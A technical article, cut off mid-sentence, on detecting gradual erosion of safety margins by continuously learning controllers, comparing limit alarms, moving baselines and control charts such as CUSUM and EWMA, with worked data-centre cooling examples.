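# Detecting gradual erosion of safety margins in continuously learning control systems

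## What is a safety margin, and how can a learning controller use it up?

A safety margin is the distance between where a plant or machine normally runs and the point at which damage becomes possible or the rules forbid operation. Maintaining a margin costs money. A data centre that keeps its server rooms colder than the servers need, for example, pays for the extra cooling. A controller that learns from operating data can find savings by reducing the margin, without anyone having decided to do so, and in steps too small to trip an alarm. Engineers need to notice this erosion before the plant reaches its limit. Whether they notice depends a good deal on whether they compare today's readings with a record from a period they judged safe or with last week's readings.

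### Feedback control, limits and margin

A feedback controller repeatedly reads a measured variable, compares it with a target (also called a setpoint), and changes a manipulated variable to close the gap. In a house with a thermostat, these are the room temperature, the temperature set on the dial and the boiler's output. In a server room, the measured variable is the air temperature in the cold aisle, the corridor from which the servers draw their air, and the manipulated variables are the fan speeds and how far the cold-water valves are open. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a room with 11 cooling units, which has 22 manipulated variables and around 80 inputs that arrive every two to five minutes.

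An operating limit is a value of a plant variable beyond which damage or an accident becomes possible, or one that the operator does not allow the variable to cross. In that data centre, the limit for the cold-aisle temperature was 25 °C.

A safety margin is commonly measured in two ways. The plain margin is the limit minus the mean, L − μ, in the variable's own units. The second measure divides that distance by the standard deviation σ, the typical size of swings around the mean, to give (L − μ)/σ. A room that averages 22 °C under a 25 °C limit has a plain margin of 3 °C. If its standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the limit is six standard deviations above the mean, but at 1.5 °C it is only two above, and ordinary swings will occasionally cross it.

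The two measures can disagree, which matters for learned control. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data-centre cooling, reports that its agent cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers when the computing load jumped. Operators had been over-cooling as a buffer against those spikes, and the company says they can now safely raise the supply water temperature. Suppose a controller halves the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 °C, and the operator then moves the mean from 3 °C below the limit to 1.5 °C below it. The margin is still six standard deviations, but a pump failure that raises the temperature by 2 °C would now push it past the limit, when the old margin would have absorbed the rise. The standard deviation reflects only the disturbances the plant has been meeting, which may not include a pump failure.

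The margin can also change because someone moves the limit. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) separates the two cases by calculating the change in margin as the change in the limit minus the change in the measured value. The test system was software that retries failed requests, with a cap of 50% on the share of attempts that are retries. Two runs both stood at 16.67%, so their margins were equal, though one had just risen to that figure and the other had just fallen to it. Lowering the cap to 20% then cut the margin from about 33 percentage points to about 3, with no change in the software's behavior. The caps were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet tied them to real service failures, but the arithmetic applies to any plant.

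### Which controllers keep learning

A fixed controller keeps the decision rule it was installed with. A periodically retrained controller gets a new rule learned from newer data. An online learner adjusts its rule at every step while it runs the plant. The last two are both continuously learning controllers, because operating data keep changing their rules after deployment. The boundary between these two is not sharp. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes practice as a cycle of learning within a deployment, learning between deployments and redeployment, and notes that the phases can overlap.

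Most of the work here uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with conventional control in a case study on a chemical reactor. A neural network calculates a valve position from the measurements, and a conventional controller moves the valve there. The network first learns on a mathematical model of the process, then is fine-tuned on data from the real process, since the model may not match reality. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes a program for 14 sluice gates on the Danish west coast that relearns its strategy at intervals during operation. It learns on a digital twin, a simulation of the sea and the fjord, using a weather forecast that is reliable for three days. The design adapts to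 rising sea levels automatically, which is convenient but means that the rise can go unnoticed.

Operators of working plants are more conservative. Neural networks have tuned cooling set points at very large data centres, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), but a controller trained by machine learning may not keep learning once it is in use. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs offline, on historical records alone, then ran it for over 2000 hours in a commercial data centre in China. They consider it nearly impossible to let a learning controller experiment on a live cooling system. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the same reason for training in a simulator, since a controller learning online might breach service requirements or overheat the equipment.

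Process plants look similar. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, reports that a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese butadiene plant for more than four years. It learned on a simulator, and operators entered its recommendations by hand for six months before it got direct control. Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stayed in place around it. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) mentions that the controller resumed without retraining after a routine shutdown, which suggests that its control rule is fixed. Yokogawa (2025) has since put several agents in charge of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They were also trained on a simulator, and the announcement describes no learning after commissioning. Phaidra calls its cooling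 agent "self-learning", but that doesn't establish whether the agent's control rule changes in service. The pattern may not carry over to office buildings or electricity grids.

The well-documented online learners are outside industrial control. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed systems should keep learning wherever they still receive a reward signal, and that most do not. Their two production examples are Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool updated every one and a half to two hours, and the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching algorithm updates its estimates from each outcome. A bad code suggestion wastes only a moment of a programmer's time. A controller that rewrites its own rule while running a refinery is still mostly a prospect. Retraining is a more immediate concern. Behdin and colleagues note that the usual "train-then-fix" system is retrained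 when its performance drops. Each round that uses the plant's own recent data could move the margin.

### Rasmussen's account of migration

The best-known explanation of why margins shrink comes from decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the firm fails economically, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third performance is no longer functionally acceptable and an accident may follow. Management pushes the point away from economic failure, which Rasmussen calls a cost gradient, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which he calls an effort gradient. Both push the point towards the third boundary. The point moves because people's work varies from day to day, which he compares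 to the Brownian motion of gas molecules, and the result "will very likely be a systematic migration" towards that boundary.

Nobody stops the erosion because hazardous plants have several layers of defence, and when one lapses, nothing visible happens to alert the people responsible. How close one department is to danger also depends on which defences other departments have let lapse. Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment weight, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, passenger numbers exceeded the limit, and operations management put the crew under time pressure. Each party was saving money or time locally, and none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen interprets the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl in the same way.

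He also doubts that widening the margin would help, because people will very likely adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counteract the gradients only as long as someone keeps them going. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people who work near it.

This account describes organisations and is based largely on accident reports. Those reports cover only cases that ended badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an organisation drifts for a while and then stops. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation study, reproduces the migration Rasmussen described in a range of scenarios. This shows that the account is coherent, but the study does not measure any real firm.

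### The same movement in an optimiser

A program rewarded for efficiency is also under pressure to save energy, and the reward function in Zhan and colleagues' data centre lets us write that pressure down. The reward subtracts a term for fan speed cubed (fan power grows with the cube of speed), a term for valve opening, and penalties for temperature. For each cold-aisle sensor, the penalty is a weight times ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the reading and ρ the limit. With temperatures in °C and the weight left out, the penalty rises by 0.5 per degree at the limit, but by only about 0.05 per degree when the reading is 3 °C below it. The pressure to stay cool therefore fades as the margin widens, while the term for a given fan speed is the same at any temperature. A learner that starts with a wide margin may well gain by using up some of it, up to the point where the saving and the penalty balance.

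Online learning would raise the temperature in small steps. The program tries small variations, and a slightly warmer setting scores better because it saves energy without crossing a limit, so the next update keeps it. The policy also shapes the data it later learns from, an effect that Behdin and colleagues call action-induced non-stationarity. After enough updates, the recent records contain only warmer rooms, so those temperatures look normal.

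However, this analogy may not hold in general. A single optimiser has an explicit objective that can include the limit, whereas the shipyard and the truck companies had no shared objective. Also, with a fixed reward and a stable plant, a competent learner should settle at the balance point, which may be well short of the limit. It would keep moving only if it learned very slowly, the plant kept changing, or managers kept adjusting the reward in favour of savings.

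A learning controller can save energy without using up the safety margin, though a poorly constrained one can use it up. On a small testbed with 22 servers and a 22 °C limit, Zhan and colleagues ran several controllers for six hours each at three load levels. Two other learning methods saved energy but exceeded the limit, while their own method always stayed within it. In the commercial data centre, their policy made the cooling 14% to 21% more efficient. In a two-day comparison there, the cold aisle ended up slightly cooler than before, because the policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves a little. However, six hours is far too short to reveal a slow migration towards the limit, and their policy had finished learning before it started controlling the cooling.

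### Words for change, and for noticing it

Covariate shift and concept drift can both affect a model that predicts cold-aisle temperature from server load and fan speed. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the outcome does not. If customers run heavier jobs in December, the model receives higher loads than before, but a given load and fan speed still produce the same temperature. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. If dust clogs an air filter, the same load and fan speed produce a warmer aisle. Either change can be abrupt or gradual. For example, a filter can collapse suddenly or clog over six months.

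Margin erosion differs from both. A learning controller that slows the fans a little each week causes covariate shift through its own actions. The predictive model may keep forecasting each warmer day correctly while the margin shrinks, so a monitor that checks only for prediction errors would not detect the erosion.

Monitors make two kinds of mistake, false alarms and late detections. A false alarm occurs when nothing has changed, for example when three warm days in a row happen by chance and the monitor calls out a technician. Detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm. If the filter begins to clog on 1 March and the alarm comes on 20 March, the delay is 19 days. For a given monitor, a more sensitive setting generally shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

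### A cooling system that warms by a hundredth of a degree a day

In a hypothetical server room, the daily peak temperature has a mean of 24.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the operating limit is 27 °C. As the controller keeps learning, it raises the mean by 0.01 °C a day, one-fiftieth of a standard deviation. After t days the mean is 24.0 + 0.01t °C, the plain margin is 3 − 0.01t °C, and the margin in standard deviations is 6 − 0.02t. The last column is based on the assumption that daily peaks follow a normal distribution and that their standard deviation stays the same.

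| Day | Mean daily peak | Margin | Margin in standard deviations | Chance that the day's peak crosses 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 6 | about 1 in a billion |
| 100 | 25.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 4 | about 1 in 30,000 |
| 200 | 26.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 250 | 26.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 300 | 27.0 °C | 0 °C | 0 | 1 in 2 |

The mean temperature reaches the limit after 300 days, but individual days exceed it sooner. If each day's variation is independent of the last, the first such day will more likely than not come by about day 210. By day 100, a third of the margin is gone, although almost nothing has happened that an operator could call an event.

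How much change a technician sees in that time depends on the baseline. On day 100, the average is about 1 °C, or two standard deviations, above a fixed baseline recorded in the first weeks and then left alone. It is only 0.07 °C above a moving baseline that follows recent data, such as the previous week's, and the difference will be the same a week later.

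## Why do alarms miss a slow loss of margin?

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes alarms as notices of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If a server room warms by a hundredth of a degree a day, operators have no reason to act today, so this warming arguably falls outside what alarms are for. Plants rely on alarms anyway, and the cooling example shows how three common types would perform. The daily peak again starts at a mean of 24.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the limit is 27 °C.

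### An alarm at the limit

An alarm at 27 °C sounds only when a day's peak crosses the limit, so it gives no warning beforehand. The probability of a crossing on day t is p(t) = 1 − Φ(6 − 0.02t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that the alarm has not sounded by day T is the product of 1 − p(t) over all days up to T, and it falls below one half at about day 210. By then the mean is 26.1 °C and 70% of the margin is gone.

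A lower alarm point gives earlier warning. The table shows how often an alarm set at each point would sound if the room never warmed, and when it would probably first sound if the room did warm.

| Alarm point | Average time between false alarms with no drift | Median first alarm with drift | Margin gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 °C | 2 years | about day 60 | 20% |
| 26.0 °C | 86 years | about day 110 | 37% |
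| 26.5 °C | over 9,000 years | about day 160 | 53% |
| 27.0 °C | over 2 million years | about day 210 | 70% |

Each half degree added to the alarm threshold delays the alarm by about 50 days, the time the drift takes to cover half a degree. The false-alarm figures assume a perfectly normal distribution and a room where nothing else changes. Heatwaves and pump trips would make false alarms much more frequent, which is a large part of why plants don't choose the first row.

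### An alarm on the rate of change

A rate-of-change alarm compares each day's peak with the previous day's. If the days vary independently, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 °C. The drift adds 0.01 °C to the difference, about a seventieth of that standard deviation. An alarm for a rise of more than 2.12 °C (three standard deviations) would sound once in 741 days with no drift and once in about 707 days with it. Those rates are too close to tell apart, and they would be the same whether the peaks were near 24 °C or 26.9 °C.

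Drift is easier to detect when the averages being compared are further apart in time. Drift changes the weekly average by 0.07 °C from one week to the next, but the difference between two weekly averages also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.27 °C. Over 15 weeks, the drift adds up to 1.05 °C, nearly four standard deviations. The older week works as a reference because the drift had barely begun when the plant recorded it. Control charts such as CUSUM, which add up small deviations from a target, also get their sensitivity from a long stretch of data.

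### An alarm relative to a moving baseline

Many modern monitors learn what is normal from recent data. A simple version keeps an exponentially weighted baseline b, which moves a fraction α of the way towards each new reading x:

b(t) = b(t−1) + α[x(t) − b(t−1)]

The alarm watches the gap g(t) = x(t) − b(t−1) between today's reading and yesterday's baseline. Leave out the random variation for a moment and let the readings rise by s a day. From one day to the next, the new reading widens the gap by s, while the baseline closes it by αg(t). Therefore

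g(t+1) = (1 − α)g(t) + s

and the gap stops growing when αg = s, that is, at g = s/α. If it starts at zero, it reaches (s/α)[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] after n days. How far the ramp has already climbed does not appear in the final value. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.01 °C, the gap settles at 0.1 °C, gets nine-tenths of the way there in 22 days, and then stays put while the room warms all the way to the limit.

When the random variation is included, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + α/(2 − α)), or 0.513 °C. An alarm set 1.5 °C above the baseline sounds about once in 580 days without drift and once in 315 days with it. Over the 300 days before the mean reaches the limit, the chance of at least one alarm is roughly 60% with the drift and 40% without it, so a single alarm is weak evidence of drift.

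Monitors of this kind are widely used on computer systems. Microsoft's cloud-monitoring service calculates alert bounds from the last 10 days of data, and *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* warns that slow changes in behavior probably won't trigger an alert. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, adds a separate check for slow erosion. It compares the average quality score of the last 7 days with that of the last 30 and warns if the 7-day average is at least 1.0 point lower. If the score falls steadily and every day is weighted equally, the two averages differ by 11.5 days' worth of decline. A score that falls by 0.08 points a day would therefore not trigger the warning, barring random variation, although it loses more than two points a month. The 30-day window catches slower declines than a comparison with the previous week would, but it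 still misses declines below a certain speed.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue more broadly in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a monitor reports depends on where it splits the data. If an engineer splits the first 100 days of the cooling record in half, the average temperatures of the two halves differ by 0.5 °C, though the room warmed by 1 °C over the 100 days.

A monitor that keeps faulty readings out of its baseline can still miss a slow loss of margin. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) describes a monitor for industrial processes that leaves its model unchanged when it classes a reading as a fault. When a normal reading brings new information, the monitor adds it to the reference data and recalculates its alarm limit. On a slow ramp, almost every reading passes as normal on the day it arrives, so the drift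 can enter the reference data. A test that compares each new version of a controller only with its predecessor has the same weakness.

Some monitors adjust the alarm threshold directly. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses one that raises its threshold after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet step, which holds the long-run alarm rate at a chosen target. On a ramp of slope c, the threshold has to rise by c per step to keep up. Each alarm above the target rate raises it by η, the size of the adjustment, so the ramp produces c/η extra alarms per step however far it has climbed, unless it is so steep that the monitor alarms at every step. In a simulation with a target rate of 10%, a sudden jump of four standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a ramp that climbed twice as far never pushed it above 14%.

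The extra alarms are still evidence if someone counts them carefully. Atarmla also simulated a second monitor that counted alarms over windows of 800 steps. This monitor caught every drift that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points when it used the correct formula for random variation in the count, but none when it used the standard binomial formula. At one reading a day, though, each window would last more than two years.

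### When staff widen the threshold

The alarm at 25.5 °C gives the earliest warning in the table, but it soon becomes a nuisance, sounding about one day in six by day 100. A technician who answers it finds every fan and valve working, because the controller is doing what it is rewarded for. Raising the alarm point to 26.5 °C looks reasonable and, with the mean at 25.0 °C, would reduce the alarms to one in two years, but it would also let the temperature drift up by most of another degree before anyone complains again. If staff keep raising the alarm point, the effect is the same as using a moving baseline.

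The refrigeration supplier AoFrio tells customers that wider temperature thresholds reduce unnecessary alerts but risk missing early problems. There are good reasons to accept that risk. AIChE's *Messages for Manufacturing Personnel* warns that an alarm limit too close to normal operation produces frequent false alarms, and that operators may overlook a real alarm on a crowded display.

Before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries*. The article traces the alarm-management guideline EEMUA 191 and the later standard ISA-18.2 to systems overloaded in this way. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm flood as a rate greater than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. In 2022, a refinery near Toledo, Ohio,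 had 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fire killed two workers, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. The board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the alarms contributed to delays and errors.

The performance targets based on these standards mostly measure the burden on the operator. A guide by the control-system supplier Emerson lists a target of one to two alarms per operator per ten minutes, and calls for action if the ten most frequent alarms make up more than 20% of the total. An alarm on a slowly drifting variable will sound more and more often, and may become one of those ten. Reviewers should investigate why, but raising the threshold improves the score just as well and takes less time. Staff may therefore raise the threshold instead, though this is an inference. The Milford Haven and Toledo cases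 show operators overwhelmed during an upset, but neither shows staff widening a threshold to accommodate slow drift.

### When the average stays still

A plant can also lose margin without its average changing. Suppose the controller learns to save energy by reacting later, and the standard deviation of the daily peak doubles to 1.0 °C while the mean stays at 24.0 °C. The limit is now three standard deviations above the mean instead of six, and the chance of crossing it on a given day rises from about one in a billion to one in 740. The monthly average still varies by only about 0.18 °C, so an alarm on the average does not go off with either kind of baseline.

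Averaging across sensors can also hide a local loss of margin. In a room with 20 sensors, a 2 °C hot spot at one sensor raises the average by only 0.1 °C. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) describes a monitor for ship motors that avoids this by taking the highest score among the temperature sensors in each motor's windings.

A monthly average would also hide the alarm flood at Toledo. The 3,712 alarms came at about 52 every ten minutes. Spread over a 30-day month with no other alarms, they average 0.86 every ten minutes, which is within Emerson's target even if one operator had received them all. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the CSB told the refinery to stop relying on a single metric averaged over a month. The refinery's current owner told the CSB that it now analyses floods daily as well as monthly and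 tracks ten-minute counts. The CSB also asked the body responsible for ISA-18.2 to add targets for individual floods, including their duration and peak rate. That request was still open in May 2025, according to a later *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

### The case for letting the baseline move

People use moving baselines despite these drawbacks because plants change for legitimate reasons, which leaves a fixed reference out of date. Petri's *Azure Monitor Adds Dynamic Thresholds to Detect Log Anomalies Without Manual Limits* reports Microsoft's argument that fixed limits can quickly become outdated, after which they either raise false alarms or miss real problems.

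Tveten and Stakkeland measured both effects on data from 45 motors on 15 ships. Their monitor predicts winding temperatures from power, speed and cooling conditions, and raises an alarm when the measured temperatures stay well above the prediction. On several ships, maintenance had changed the cooling, and one motor then ran about 7 °C below its prediction. The researchers added simulated overheating faults to the records and also reversed the real shifts to test upward ones. After an upward shift, the monitor with a fixed reference raised 189 false alarms, while two versions with adapting references raised 4 and 10. The adapting versions missed more faults, 95 compared with 58 for the fixed reference. After the real, downward shifts, the fixed reference missed 68 faults and the adapting versions missed 30, because a motor that normally runs cool has to heat up further before the fixed reference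 shows it as abnormal.

A stale reference also kept an alarm from sounding at Toledo. One level gauge on a fuel gas drum was calibrated for a liquid about as dense as water. When the drum filled with naphtha, which is much less dense, the reading levelled off at around 67% of the gauge's span, while other instruments showed the span full. The CSB found that the reading never reached the trigger point for the drum's "high-high" alarm, which is set above the ordinary high-level alarm.

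The ship results depend on the assumption that faults develop faster than drift. Tveten and Stakkeland treat a change that develops over a few hours as a fault and one that lasts for more than a day as a drift to adapt to. They make the baseline trail the data by longer than any overheating event should last, so that it doesn't absorb a fault. This suits a motor that overheats in an afternoon, but in margin erosion the slow change is the dangerous one, and their method would adapt to it. A trailing lag of l days widens the gap on a ramp from s/α to s/α + sl, but in the cooling example the lag would have to be 90 days for the gap to reach 1 °C.

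### Fixed or moving

A slower baseline has the same problem. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the gap in the cooling example grows toward 1 °C and reaches 0.63 °C by day 100, enough to raise the alarm rate noticeably. But if the operator deliberately lets the room run 1 °C warmer, the slow baseline takes about 230 days to absorb nine-tenths of the change, compared with 22 days for the fast one. At first the alarm would sound about one day in six for an approved change, and staff would be tempted to widen the threshold or reset the baseline.

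A completely fixed baseline removes the lag but doesn't guarantee detection. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained simulated walking robots, recorded how well a model predicted their movements over 300 steps, and then fed them a steadily growing sensor error for up to 700 more. Below a certain rate of growth, none of the three types of detector caught the error, even though all of them used the original 300 steps as their baseline. Atarmla cites this as an example of how self-adjusting monitors behave, which is doubtful because Hong's baselines were fixed. A simpler explanation is that the slowest errors had too little time to stand out from random variation, and a longer run might have exposed them.

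Part of the conflict between the two kinds of reference is unavoidable. Suppose a monitor must keep its false-alarm rate low under any legitimate warming or cooling of up to 0.005 °C a day. If the room is legitimately cooling at that rate while the controller warms it by 0.01 °C a day, the readings rise by 0.005 °C a day. A legitimate warming could produce the same readings, so no calculation on the temperatures alone can distinguish the two cases. Atarmla proves the general result that a monitor that must tolerate drift up to a given speed cannot reliably detect faults that develop at up to twice that speed, however large they eventually become.

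This worst-case result assumes a limit on the speed of legitimate drift but not on its total. Correcting the readings for season and load reduces the drift that a monitor has to tolerate. An engineer may also know that legitimate changes never add up to more than 0.5 °C. Tveten and Stakkeland mention limiting the baseline's adjustment as a simple extension of their method. If the cooling baseline could never move more than 0.5 °C from its original value, an alarm threshold set 1.5 °C above the current baseline could never rise above 26.0 °C. Someone would still have to decide how much movement was legitimate and refuse to raise the limit when the alarms became annoying.

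## How soon can control charts detect a small shift or a steady trend?

Factories use control charts to catch production faults before they spoil many parts. A chart compares new readings with the mean and standard deviation from a period when the process ran well. Because this reference is fixed, even a very slow drift eventually becomes measurable. How long that takes depends on how the chart combines the readings and how accurate the reference is.

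### From single readings to running sums

The Shewhart chart, one of the earliest control charts, checks each reading separately and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. The 25.5 °C alarm in the cooling example is the upper limit of such a chart, three standard deviations above the baseline mean of 24.0 °C. The chart catches large jumps quickly, but it would not raise an alarm if the daily peak were 24.8 °C nine days in a row, even though such a run would be extremely unlikely if the mean were still 24.0 °C.

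The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up this kind of evidence. It converts each reading x into standard deviations from the baseline, y = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, and keeps a running sum:

C(t) = max[0, C(t−1) + y(t) − k]

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, that would happen on the fifth day at 24.8 °C. A second sum with the signs reversed is used to detect falls.

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. With k = 0.5, the sum tends to grow only if the mean is more than half a standard deviation above the baseline. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect. A higher h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The sum restarts from zero whenever it would go negative because, as *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains, a negative sum only shows that recent data looked normal. Without the restart, a cool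 month could build up a large negative sum that later warming would have to cancel before the sum could rise towards h.

The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart smooths the readings instead:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1)

The smoothed value z starts at the baseline mean, and the chart raises an alarm when z is more than Lσ√(λ/(2−λ)) away from that mean, with slightly tighter limits for the first few readings. The recursion is the same as for the moving baseline described earlier, but here the chart tests the smoothed value against a fixed reference. A small λ averages over a longer period and suits smaller shifts. For a shift of half a standard deviation, *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) found shorter delays with λ = 0.152 than with 0.206 or 0.25.

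The table gives average run lengths from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* for charts that detect both rises and falls. The calculations assume independent, normally distributed readings and an exactly known baseline, which no real plant has.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
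| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With one reading a day, the CUSUM would take 38 days on average to detect a 0.25 °C rise in the server room's temperature, and the Shewhart chart would take 155. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for large jumps, so many plants could reasonably run both.

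The same chapter describes a chart for variability, which would catch the case in which a controller doubles the size of the daily swings without changing their average. It applies a CUSUM to a transformed value, (√|y| − 0.822)/0.349, which rises on average when swings in either direction grow. This chart averages 251 readings between false alarms and detects a 50% increase in the standard deviation after an average of 19 readings, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity. A change in the mean also affects the transformed value, so an engineer needs a chart of the mean as well to tell what has changed.

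Operators may want extra sensitivity for a while after installing a new version of the controller. They can get it by starting the sum at h/2, which cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4 and shortens the mean time to a false alarm only from 465 readings to 430. The baseline should still come from the original safe period rather than from the latest version.

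### The fastest possible detection

The theory of quickest change detection deals with how short the delay can be for a given false-alarm rate. The answer depends on how the delay is defined, because a chart may respond faster if the change begins just after a few high readings. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes Lorden's cautious criterion, which uses the average delay for the worst possible starting time and the worst possible readings before it. The aim is to minimise this worst-case delay while keeping the mean time to a false alarm at or above a chosen value γ.

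Lorden showed that CUSUM achieves this in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion for any false-alarm rate, as Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) recount in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. The proof assumes independent readings, a sudden change and known distributions before and after it.

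The optimal CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios. For each reading, it takes the probability density after the change, f₁, divides it by the density before the change, f₀, and takes the natural logarithm. If the readings are normal and the mean rises by δ standard deviations, this comes to

log[f₁(y)/f₀(y)] = δ(y − δ/2)

This is the earlier sum with k = δ/2, multiplied by a constant δ that only rescales the threshold. The usual rule for choosing k therefore follows from the theory.

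The average of this logarithm after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which measures how much evidence of the change a typical reading provides. For the normal shift, D = δ²/2. The sum has to reach roughly log γ to keep false alarms rare enough, and it climbs by D per reading, so

delay ≈ log γ / D

Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay, whereas doubling γ adds only 0.69/D readings. In Xie and colleagues' example, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, so each reading adds only 0.005 to the sum on average. In their one simulated run, a threshold of 2 gave an alarm 60 readings after the change, but a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm long before the change. The 60-reading delay was short by chance, since the sum needs 400 readings to reach 2 at its average rate.

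The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate only when γ is very large. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has a mean time to a false alarm of 465 days when used to detect shifts in both directions, and 931 days when used to detect only rises. In the rise-only case, the formula gives a mean detection delay of 13.7 days for a shift of one standard deviation, while the calculated average is 10.4 days.

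### Steady trends

A trend provides more evidence each day as the mean moves further from the baseline. In the cooling example, the mean rises by s = 0.02 standard deviations a day. Leaving out random variation, the CUSUM stays at zero until the rise exceeds k, which happens on day k/s. The excess then grows by s a day, so after n more days the sum is about sn²/2, and it reaches h when n = √(2h/s). The alarm therefore comes at about

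k/s + √(2h/s)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives day 25 + 22 = 47. By then the mean is 24.47 °C and 16% of the margin is gone.

With random variation, the alarm would probably come sooner, because a few warm days can raise the sum before day 25. A rough estimate, based on run lengths for constant shifts, is about day 40. The alarm set at 25.5 °C first sounds at about day 60 and gives slightly more false alarms, so CUSUM is better here too. Its advantage is smaller than for a constant shift of half a standard deviation, because a trend soon becomes large enough to show in single readings.

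Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that keep developing after they begin. They replace D with g(n), the total divergence over the first n readings after the change. The best achievable delay is then roughly the n at which g(n) reaches log γ. Their worked example is a mean that grows exponentially, as infections can at the start of an epidemic wave, but the method also covers a straight line. On day i of a ramp, the mean has moved by si standard deviations and the divergence is (si)²/2. Adding these up gives

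g(n) = s²(1² + 2² + … + n²)/2 ≈ s²n³/6

and setting this equal to log γ gives

n ≈ (6 log γ / s²)^(1/3)

By then the mean has moved by sn, or (6s log γ)^(1/3) standard deviations. When s is smaller, detection takes longer, but the mean has moved less by the time it happens. The table uses γ = 931 days and the original margin of 3 °C.

| Warming per day | CUSUM alarm without noise | Margin used | First-order theory | Margin used |
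|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | day 10 | 32% | day 10 | 34% |
| 0.01 °C | day 47 | 16% | day 47 | 16% |
| 0.001 °C | day 321 | 11% | day 217 | 7% |

According to the theory, a ramp ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect but uses less than half as much margin. The CUSUM is slow to detect the slowest ramp because k = 0.5 is too large for it. A suitable k here is about 0.2, roughly half the shift the ramp will have reached when detected. Random variation also matters much more on this ramp, and would probably make the untuned chart signal earlier, at five or six months.

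The theory also suggests that a chart can keep false alarms rare without much delay in detection. The simple alarm at 26.0 °C gives one false alarm in 86 years and first sounds at about day 110, while the formula gives about 54 days for the same false-alarm rate. The formula's figures are approximate, and a real chart can do somewhat better or worse. For instance, the rough estimate for the CUSUM is day 40, earlier than the formula's 47.

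The result that slower drift uses less margin depends on a fixed and correct reference. If an engineer instead runs the CUSUM on deviations from the moving baseline with α = 0.1, the gap settles at 0.2 standard deviations, below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum has no upward trend however warm the room becomes. A fixed reference also has to stay correct until the chart detects the drift. For a rise of 0.001 °C a day, that takes about seven months, during which the seasons and the computing load may also change.

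### Which chart does best on a trend

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart does not require an engineer to choose the size of the change in advance. For every possible starting day, the version for trends finds the slope that best fits the readings since then and calculates how much better it explains them than no change does. If j counts the days since the supposed start, the score is

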